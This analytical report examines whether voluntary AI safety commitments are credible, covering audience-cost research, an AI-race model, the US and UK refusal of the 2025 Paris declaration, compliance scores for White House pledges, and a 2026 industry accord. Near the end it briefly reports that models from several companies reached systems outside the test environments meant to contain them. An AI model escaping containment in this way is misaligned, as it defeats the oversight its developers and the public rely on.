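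Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states generally avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. Instead, they make commitments that leave them a way out. The clause in the Seoul commitments that lets companies' approaches "evolve" would fit this pattern, although Reiter's evidence concerns war.

The experimental and historical findings can both be right. Voters may dislike clearly broken promises, and leaders who know this may avoid making clear promises. That would partly explain why so few leaders have been punished. Even so, if the drafters of an AI declaration word a promise to avoid the penalty, the promise does not bind anyone.

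Most of this research concerns threats to act, but many AI commitments are promises not to act. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, argue that if voters value consistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Takei (2025), cited in *Demonstrating Restraint*, concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make such promises credible.

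None of these studies measured how customers, employees or investors react when an AI company breaks its word. Snyder and Borghard find that audience costs, when they appear, tend to arise where the public already favoured a hard line and had pressed the leader to make the threat. If the same holds for AI, a safety promise that voters or customers demanded would be more binding than one that officials and companies negotiated among themselves.

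### Promises in an AI race

Penalties play a similar role in a mathematical model of AI competition from *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). In the model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. Each developer can take precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and risk a disaster that wipes out its own winnings. Over time, developers tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most.

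If careless developers move 1.5 times as fast, two careful developers do better than two careless ones when the risk of disaster is above about 33%. But carelessness still tends to spread when the risk is below about 78%, because a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Between those two levels, developers would be better off if all of them were careful, but competition pushes them toward carelessness.

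Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to be careful. A promise takes effect only if both sides make it. If a developer breaks it, its partner or an outside institution can slow that developer down as punishment. Developers that decline to promise face no punishment.

In the lower part of the dilemma range, the developers that did best made promises, kept them and punished partners that broke theirs. At higher risks, careful developers did well without making promises. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that made promises and broke them survived. Developers in the dilemma range were also less careful when an institution's punishments were weaker.

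Punishing only broken promises also seems to have an advantage in the model. When the risk was low, punishing all careless conduct suppressed fast development that would have left developers better off. Under voluntary commitments, developers that wanted to move fast could openly refuse to sign. Refusal is therefore an honest signal in this model, and the damage comes from false promises.

These results depend on the generous assumption that developers and institutions can always tell who has broken a promise, which sets p at 1. The model also counts only the developers' gains and losses, so the result that carelessness is sometimes better for everyone leaves out any harm to the public.

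Real developers may also learn to send a convincing signal without changing their conduct. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, which introduced the idea of fakeability, argues that statements of ethical commitment alone cannot signal ethical intent.

A signal that tracks conduct can stop doing so once companies know how observers use it. In the audit example, suppose consultants learn to get a careless company through for $4 million instead of $9 million. The company then gains $1 million by taking part, and observers learn no more from the audit than from the flat fee. A stricter standard may separate careless companies from careful ones again, but according to the same work, expensive signals can be incompatible with competitive success. An audit that costs a careful company $6 million would drive that company away too.

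### Removing one's own options

*Demonstrating Restraint* applies the four kinds of cost to a harder case, in which the United States has to convince rivals that it would not use a lead in AI to threaten their survival.

Sunk and installment costs are poor signals of restraint here. A restrained state and an aggressive one both want to avoid an early attack by a frightened rival, but the aggressive one has more to gain because it can exploit its lead later. Suppose avoiding the attack is worth 10 to the restrained state and 30 to the aggressive one. The aggressive state would then accept any cost that the restrained one would.

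Tied hands fail for a different reason. The penalty for breaking a commitment has to outweigh what even an aggressive state would gain from exploiting its lead, which could be enormous. That penalty may shrink, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and a state that dominates all others has less to fear from their retaliation. A signal that reflects a leader's real intentions today can also become unreliable if a new leader takes office or power changes the leader's aims.

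Reducible costs look somewhat better. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. The penalty would not depend on angry voters. But the assets would have to be worth more than the gains from aggression, and a sum that seems huge now could look trivial after rapid economic growth.

The requirements are less strict if rivals are unsure that such a lead is possible or that the United States would abuse it. A signal then only has to reduce their fear enough that attacking no longer seems worthwhile, and several weak measures together might do that.

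A more drastic approach is to remove the option of breaking the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build only AI systems that lack the most threatening capabilities, or systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty even when their operator orders them to. If the guarantee held, other countries would not have to rely on American intentions.

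Such a guarantee would be very hard to build. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. A system that passes every test might still help design a successor without the same limits, or produce ordinary scientific research with military uses.

Rivals would also have to be able to check the commitment. They would need evidence that the systems they know about are safe and that no others exist. Ruling out a secret system could mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States, including in data centres whose owners want to keep their methods from those rivals.

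## The US and UK refusal to sign the Paris declaration

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. It ended with the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, called the Paris declaration here. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both signed the Bletchley declaration, did not. Most governments sign texts of this kind whatever they intend to do, so observers learn little from a signature. They may learn more from a refusal, but only if they can work out the reason for it.

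### What the signers agreed to

The declaration lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, avoiding market concentration, "making AI sustainable for people and the planet" and closer international cooperation. Most of its sentences report what happened at the summit ("we have discussed") or "recognize" a need, and few promise anything. The most concrete project, a platform for AI in the public interest, belonged to nine founding governments, so the other signers had no part in it. The signers also backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They reaffirmed a commitment from the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations text, to start a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel. They set no deadlines and promised no legislation.

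The better figure for the number of signers is 60, made up of 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission, although some reports say 61. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a list naming all 60, and Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), of the news service MLex, reported the same count on the day. The press copy from the French president's office, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), also has 58 entries for states, but it lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. It then adds 15 organisations, including the UN and the AI company Hugging Face.

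Sources differ on whether the figure of 61 includes regional blocs. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 61 "countries and regional blocs". Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61 countries and added the two blocs separately. A late signature is possible, since French officials had said that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit, but neither of the two lists names 61 states.

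All 27 EU member states are among the signatories, and their delegations had voted for endorsement by 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). One joint decision may therefore account for 28 of the 60 signatures, those of the member states and the EU itself.

### What the two governments said

Vice President JD Vance said on the second day that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and insisted that AI must stay free of ideological bias. He also said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. But he also asked for international rules that foster AI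 rather than strangle it.

The White House did not immediately explain why it had not signed. CSIS relays reports that American officials disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration. It objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. When reporters asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the prime minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", as the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reported.

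Britain did support two other initiatives at the summit. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists ten governments that supported a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, including the UK but not the US, although the American companies Nvidia, IBM and Salesforce joined as members. Agencies from 18 other countries, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, co-signed *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, but no American agency did.

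Neither text was demanding. The coalition exists for dialogue and joint projects, and the cyber document describes its guidance as a contribution to discussion. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, later told Parliament that the UK had also signed an agreement on AI and the workforce.

### The same words at Bletchley

The Bletchley declaration of November 2023 focused on the most capable models and their potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its signers agreed to identify shared risks and build policies in response. The Paris declaration commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments companies made there, but does not mention catastrophic risk. The only risks it promises to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see.

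That contrast fits the British complaint, but the UK had less reason to be surprised by the gap on national security. A footnote limits the Paris text to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and the UK had hosted the first of those summits and co-hosted the second. But national security covers more than military uses. A terrorist who uses a commercial chatbot to plan an attack is a civil user, so the Paris text could have dealt with such cases.

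The American objection to the wording holds up less well when the Paris declaration is compared with the Bletchley declaration. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley text, which also mentions inclusive AI, the digital divide and sustainable growth. Those terms are more prominent in the Paris text, starting with its title, but the change of US administration was the larger difference between the two summits.

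### Why a refusal can say more than a signature

Suppose an observer puts the chance that a government will pass a binding AI law at 30%. Out of 100 such governments, 30 would pass one and 70 would not. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second refuse to sign a summit declaration, 3 refusals come from governments that would legislate and 21 from governments that would not.

Of the 24 governments that refuse to sign, 3 would legislate, so after a refusal the observer should put the chance of a law at 12.5%. Of the 76 that sign, 27 would legislate, so a signature raises the estimate only to about 36%.

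A refusal moves the estimate further than a signature does because fewer governments refuse. The revised estimates must average 30% across all 100 governments, so the shift of 17.5 percentage points for the 24 that refuse balances the shift of about 5.5 points for the 76 that sign.

Rarity alone does not make a refusal informative, as the table shows. All four rows start from an estimate of 30%.

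| Refusals among governments that would legislate | Refusals among governments that would not | Chance of a law after a refusal | Chance of a law after a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 12.5% | 36% |
| 1% | 3% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 3% | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 10% | 56% | 25% |

Refusals are ten times rarer in the second row than in the first, but they are equally informative because the likelihood ratio is the same. Their rarity only makes signatures almost uninformative. In the third row, refusals are rare and uninformative, as they might be if governments refused over drafting disputes unrelated to their plans. In the fourth row, governments refuse mainly because they find the declaration too weak, so a refusal raises the probability of a law.

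The 28 countries that signed at Bletchley are a reasonable group for judging how rare refusals were in Paris, since all of them had shown that they would sign a summit text on AI. Of these, 22 also signed in Paris. The other six were the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The absence of the last four drew far less comment and is weaker evidence of refusal, because a government can be missing from a list for routine reasons such as a late approval or a low-level delegation. The same caution applies to companies missing from the September 2026 accord in Washington. Meta's open refusal to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025 is closer to the British and American case.

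### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for the American refusal is hostility to regulation, which would put it in the first row of the table. Vance's speech supports this directly. Hostility to regulation also explains why no American agency signed the cybersecurity document. The declaration's "inclusive and sustainable" language cannot explain that, because the cybersecurity document contains nothing about inclusivity and little that a critic of regulation could call ideological. It builds on guidelines that American and British agencies issued together in 2023. Possibly nobody asked an American agency to sign, or the three-week-old administration had not yet decided what to do about such texts.

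The declaration's wording probably mattered too. Jeni Tennison of the campaign group Connected by Data, quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, found the refusal unsurprising from an administration that treated such wording as unacceptable. An objection to wording is weaker evidence about future AI law than hostility to regulation is, because a government could dislike the word "inclusive" and still license AI developers.

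The UK joined the sustainability coalition on the same day it refused to sign the declaration, so hostility to sustainability language does not explain its refusal. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, suggest two other motives: strategic alignment with the United States, and an existing preference for lighter rules than the EU's. The timing lends some support to the first, because President Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium and the British government was trying to stay on good terms with him. UKAI, a British trade body for AI companies, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. But the UK also joined two texts that the US stayed out of, which it had no need to do if it wanted only to please Washington.

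In *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, Critch and Luke trace the UK's refusal to the government's search for economic growth, not to a sudden turn towards Trump. In its AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, the government had already presented light regulation as a strength that would attract investment. On this account, the refusal still makes a binding law less likely, but its cause is domestic and would remain if relations with Washington soured.

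The UK government's own explanation supports the opposite interpretation. If it refused because the text was too weak on security and governance, the UK belongs in the fourth row, among governments that refuse because they want more. This is plausible, since others made similar criticisms. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had urged countries not to sign because it found the declaration vague and unambitious. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted international talks to address security risks more fully.

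Yet the stated reason is itself cheap talk, and British ministers gave observers little evidence to check it against. Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in March that the UK had "worked hard to agree text" but had not agreed to all of it, and she did not say which parts were in dispute. When a member of the House of Lords asked in February whether the government intended to suggest any amendments, Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the official reasons and named none. Publishing an amendment would have been an easy way to show that Britain had wanted a stronger text, although diplomats often keep such drafts private. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

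Ministers gave much the same explanation in February, March and July. They were all repeating one government position, so the later statements add almost nothing to the first.

An observer who is unsure of the motive may learn nothing from the refusal. Suppose the observer thinks the first and fourth rows of the table are equally likely to describe the British case. The average refusal rate is then 20% both for governments that would legislate (the average of 10% and 30%) and for those that would not. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the observer's estimate stays at 30%.

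### What observers already knew

American policy was public before the summit. President Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025 and signed his own three days later. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* links Vance's position to Trump's order, and Vance mentioned the order in Paris, along with an action plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

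An observer who had followed these events might have put the chance of a binding federal AI law at 5% before the summit. With the likelihood ratio from the first row of the table, the American refusal would lower that to about 1.7%. Even this drop of just over 3 points overstates the effect, because the policy behind the January orders probably led to the refusal too, so someone who knew the policy would have expected the refusal.

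British intentions were less settled. The government had planned to regulate the most powerful models, and a letter from HM Treasury in early 2025 repeated a commitment to make the UK's AI Safety Institute a statutory body. But the government's January action plan favoured light regulation. Because observers were less certain about Britain's intentions, new evidence could change their views more. They learned little from the American refusal, although its motive was fairly clear. The British refusal surprised them, but it was hard to tell why Britain had refused.

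### Did signing cost anything?

If signing the Paris declaration had no drawbacks and earned even a little goodwill, every government would sign. The US and UK refused despite predictable criticism, so they must have thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. If they expected little goodwill from signing, even small drawbacks could have been enough.

The refusal also does not show that the declaration constrained the governments that signed it. A government that signed and then ignored the text would face almost no penalty, because the text contains so little that critics could cite. The likely drawbacks came from signing itself. The American administration would have endorsed language it opposed at home, and the British government might have irritated an ally during a trade dispute. These drawbacks would have arisen in February 2025, whatever either government did about AI afterwards.

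Such a cost can still separate types, as Spence's condition requires, if it is higher for some governments than for others. But here it separates governments that are comfortable endorsing a multilateral text on inclusion and sustainability from those that are not. The Chinese government could sign at little cost, and its signature provides almost no information about how it will control its own developers.

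Refusing may also have brought rewards. Vance was speaking to voters and technology companies at home as well as to the leaders in the hall, and a public refusal made his warning to European regulators more vivid. If the administration expected applause for staying out, losing that applause was another disadvantage of signing.

### What the two governments did next

Both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Days after the summit, the UK renamed its body the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British name is modest evidence that the government's complaint about national security was sincere, because the two match. The name would also suit a government that wanted to sound less like a regulator or more like the US government. Renaming an institute is easy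 whatever the motive, and it does not show whether the institute's work changed.

The UK's AI bill is a better test because legislation takes effort and binds people. If the government had refused to sign because it wanted firmer governance, one would expect it to press ahead with the bill, but Critch and Luke report that it delayed the bill indefinitely. In July 2025, five months after Paris, the UK had still not produced a law. A minister wrote to a member of the House of Lords that month that the government remained "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation" and was refining its proposals (Twycross, 2025). This favours the growth and alignment explanations over the official one, but doesn't decide between them.

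For more than a year, the United States acted as expected. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out more than 90 federal measures meant to keep the country in the lead. Then, in June 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare described the result as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

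The order is voluntary on its face, which supports reading the Paris refusal as a sign that the administration would not seek a new AI statute. But anyone who took the refusal as a sign that Washington would leave developers alone was badly wrong, because the government used existing export controls to take a company's leading products off the market.

The refusal to sign and the forced withdrawal are compatible if the administration objected mainly to limits from abroad and still wanted wide discretion over its own industry. In Paris, Vance's sharpest words were about foreign governments restricting American companies. More capable models may also have changed the administration's mind in the 16 months between the two events, since the withdrawal is hard to reconcile with Vance's promise to avoid heavy precaution. In either case, a government's refusal to sign a declaration is better evidence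 of its attitude to that sort of declaration than of its attitude to controlling AI.

### Both signed in New Delhi

A year after Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Little can be inferred from their signatures alone because the list of endorsers is so mixed, but they help in judging the explanations for the two countries' refusal to sign in Paris.

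The US signed the New Delhi declaration, so it does not refuse all multilateral texts on AI. The Paris signers affirmed priorities of their own and reaffirmed a commitment to UN processes on AI governance, whereas the New Delhi endorsers mostly "take note of" voluntary charters and principles. An administration that wanted to avoid even the appearance of an obligation could sign the New Delhi text more easily. The setting may also have mattered, because Vance spoke in Paris during a dispute with the EU over its technology laws, and India was not a party to that dispute.

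The UK's signature in New Delhi is hard to reconcile with its refusal in Paris. A list of voluntary charters offers no more "practical clarity on global governance" than the Paris text did, so if the UK had firmly required that clarity in 2025, it had grounds to refuse again. Perhaps the government had concluded that refusing in Paris brought more criticism than benefit.

Britain and the United States have also acted alike at every summit, signing at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi and refusing in Paris. Three of these four matches are weak evidence for the alignment explanation, because when nearly every government present signs, two allies will match whether or not one is following the other. Only the Paris summit could help distinguish following from independent agreement, because both countries refused there while 22 of the other 26 countries that had signed at Bletchley signed.

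### How the signatories compare

According to the invented example, signing should raise the chance of a binding law only slightly. A fair test of this requires signatories similar to the US and the UK, chosen without looking at what they did afterwards. The Seoul declaration of May 2024 provides such a group, as it had only 11 signatories, including the US and the UK. Five governments remain after excluding those two, the EU and its member states, and all five signed in Paris.

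| Paris signatory | General AI legislation |
|---|---|
| Australia | In December 2025, set aside a plan for mandatory safeguards and chose to rely on existing law |
| Canada | Its proposed AI act lapsed in January 2025, a month before Paris |
| Japan | Passed an act promoting AI in May 2025, with no penalties for companies |
| Singapore | Relies mainly on voluntary guidance |
| South Korea | Passed a framework act with fines in December 2024, in force from January 2026 |

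South Korea is the only one of the five with a general AI law that carries fines, and its parliament passed that law before the summit. Observers therefore did not need South Korea's signature in Paris to predict its policy, because they could already read the statute. Japan passed its act after the summit, but Vance might have welcomed that kind of law.

The EU had also legislated before it signed, and moved away from further rules around the time of the summit. Tasioulas and his co-authors note that it abandoned a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which American businesses had criticised. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that President Macron, the summit's host, called for less red tape in his closing speech but also defended regulation as a source of trust.

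The promise closest to the wording of the Paris declaration came from the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. In 2024 its leaders promised to work to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". In June 2025 the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) gave full marks to the United States, the United Kingdom and every other member except France, which received a partial score. Part of the American record dates from Biden's last months in office, so the score is a poor guide to the Trump administration. Almost all of the British record belongs to the Labour government that refused to sign in Paris, since it took office in July 2024, a few weeks after the G7 leaders made the promise. The UK scored higher than France, which hosted the Paris summit, and on legislation its delayed bill leaves it close to Australia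 and Canada, which both signed.

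## Voluntary pledges to governments and what the signers did next

Company pledges to governments are often specific enough to check. In the fullest check so far, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the pledge. The commitment to study societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the pledge described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled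 the rest with their two colleagues.

Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%, or 53% in another version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies scored worst on securing model weights, which a thief could use to run a model without its developer's safeguards. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

### What a score of zero means

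A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept the promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Suppose two companies guard their model weights equally well, but one describes its precautions and the other stays silent to avoid helping thieves. The first could score 67%, the highest mark any company received for weight security, and the second would score zero. The low average is therefore weak evidence that security was lax, and much better evidence that outsiders could not assess it.

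The scores can also overstate what companies have done. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them have no models that produce either. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even if a company's other actions undercut them. For example, Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

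Vague wording made some promises easy to keep. A year after the first signatures, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who thought that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, and Google, Microsoft and Meta arguably complied even though their reward schemes excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The article also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. A yes-or-no indicator for internal testing would not distinguish this from six months of careful testing.

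The July 2023 pledge was also narrow, applying only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, including GPT-4, so it did not cover new models that were slightly weaker. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best.

### Why the early signers scored higher

The companies that signed first scored well above those that signed later. So did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models.

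| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74% |
| Other signers | 10 | 41% |

Wang and colleagues favour selection as the explanation. They suspect the early signers' business already fitted the commitments better. Another possible explanation is constraint, since the early signers had two more months to act and felt more public pressure to do so. But two months is a small difference when both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended.

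The effect of signing early is hard to separate from the effect of forum membership, because all six forum members signed in July 2023 and no September signer belonged to the forum. Inflection, a chatbot developer, was the only early signer outside the forum, and it scored 37%, below the September average. This is only weak evidence that early signing did little by itself, because Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024.

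Joining the forum may have changed what companies did, since the forum publishes technical guidance on meeting voluntary commitments. Membership also raised scores directly, because the researchers awarded one indicator, for taking part in a body that shares information about risks, largely on the basis of membership. But one indicator out of 30 is worth only 3 percentage points, and the gap between members and other signers is 34 points. Most of the rest probably reflects the kinds of companies involved. OpenAI and Anthropic sell advanced models and employ large research teams to study them, while Salesforce and Palantir mainly build products for businesses, so several of the commitments hardly applied to Salesforce and Palantir.

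None of these comparisons shows what the pledge changed, because all 16 companies signed it. The study also has no baseline. The researchers searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, months before the first signature, so some of the actions they counted may predate the pledge.

A better test would score signers and similar non-signers on the same indicators just before July 2023 and again later. Suppose signers rose from 40% to 70% and non-signers from 35% to 55%. If both groups would have improved at the same pace without the pledge, it accounts for 10 points of the signers' 30-point gain. Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral could serve as non-signers, but only until May 2024, when both signed the Seoul commitments. Apple could serve for a year, until it signed the White House pledge.

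### A programme with a comparison group

Researchers have made this kind of comparison in the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies came under pressure to show they could operate safely. At the end of the 1980s their trade association launched the Responsible Care programme. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but faced no explicit penalty for ignoring them.

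King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on roughly 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. American law required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers did not rely on members' voluntary statements about the programme. They weighted the releases by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and tracked whether each plant improved against that benchmark.

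Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Membership was therefore evidence of a worse record, with a likelihood ratio below 1 for the hypothesis that a company was clean. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

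*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied the programme from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kind of company that joined. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

Non-members may have cleaned up partly because Responsible Care raised expectations of the whole industry, in which case both studies understate its benefits. The AI pledges may also have attracted better companies than Responsible Care did, but the early AI signers' higher scores can't establish this because they are based on what companies published. A study that scored chemical companies on their published policies would probably also have ranked members above non-members, since members had adopted the codes. King and Lenox reached a different answer because they could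 measure pollution, whereas no law requires AI companies to report an equivalent figure for risk.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Some promises look precise enough to check without a large study. In July 2023, the month of the first White House pledges, OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised this work 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. The promise looked like a costly signal because compute, or computing power, is expensive and product teams also want it.

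In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune that the team had never received the promised share (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, 2024). Outsiders learned of the shortfall only through Leike and Kahn's sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said its requests for more computing power were repeatedly refused.

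Even the insiders were unsure how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it had promised 20 units over four years. It could have provided 5 a year, or 1 a year for three years and 17 in the last, which would have let it claim to be on schedule after providing almost nothing in the first year. The promise covered only computing power "secured to date", so the promised amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If OpenAI had 800 units by the fourth year, 5 units would be less than 1% of them.

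In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as OpenAI's promise from a year earlier, but the 20% now applied to a larger total. A much wider range of work could also count towards it, perhaps including the filters that block harmful requests to the company's products. OpenAI did not publish figures that would let anyone check either version.

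The 20% figure did little to strengthen deterrence by raising the chance of detection, because outsiders could not see OpenAI's total computing power or how the company divided it. The reputational penalty came ten months later, through two resignations and a news report, after the company had used the computing power for something else.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks was much easier to check. The 16 signers had until the Paris summit in February 2025, and outsiders only had to look at their websites.

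*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published policies in March 2025. Ten were original signers of the Seoul commitments, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. Six original signers were not on the list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

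Three of the ten had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023 and Google DeepMind a few days beforehand. The other 13 signers still had to write one, and seven did so by the deadline.

The publication dates are the best evidence that the promise constrained those seven companies. The Korean company Naver published its framework in 2024, but Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all published theirs in the first days of February 2025, just before the summit or as it opened. If the promise had only attracted companies that already planned to publish, the dates would probably have been more scattered. Every company on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments, which is consistent with both explanations.

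A company can publish a framework without changing its conduct. xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft that applied only to future models not yet in development, and it promised a revised version within three months. In May 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI had missed that date, and xAI published the revised version in August. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so the versions that met the Seoul deadline may no longer describe the companies' current plans.

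Still, the Seoul promise was kept better than OpenAI's. It was easier to keep, and it had a deadline, so outsiders could see who had kept it. Six companies missed the deadline without any obvious penalty, which suggests that the others complied because it was easy and missing the deadline would have been a little embarrassing. A promise to delay a product would have been a harder test of the companies' commitment.

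### The accord of September 2026

The latest pledge to the White House is the accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Its published title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence, but it is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has four points, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

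- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop models from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and to make sure that the company acts on them.

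The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

Their absence is weak evidence of how careful the two companies are. Wang and colleagues scored Microsoft at 73% and Amazon at 67%, an average of 70%. The five accord signers they scored average 71%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 50% for Nvidia. xAI has no score because it never signed the 2023 pledges. A company might also stay out because it wants to avoid a promise it would have to keep, or because it dislikes a text that a rival wrote.

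According to Stan, Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft, and Huang gathered support for it. A signer that writes its own promise has good reason to choose terms it can easily meet. This seems to have happened to some extent. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. The part about hacking responded to a more recent problem. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had reached systems outside the test environments meant to contain them, so all three had reason to want to appear responsible in public, whether or not they planned to change much.

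### "Morally binding"

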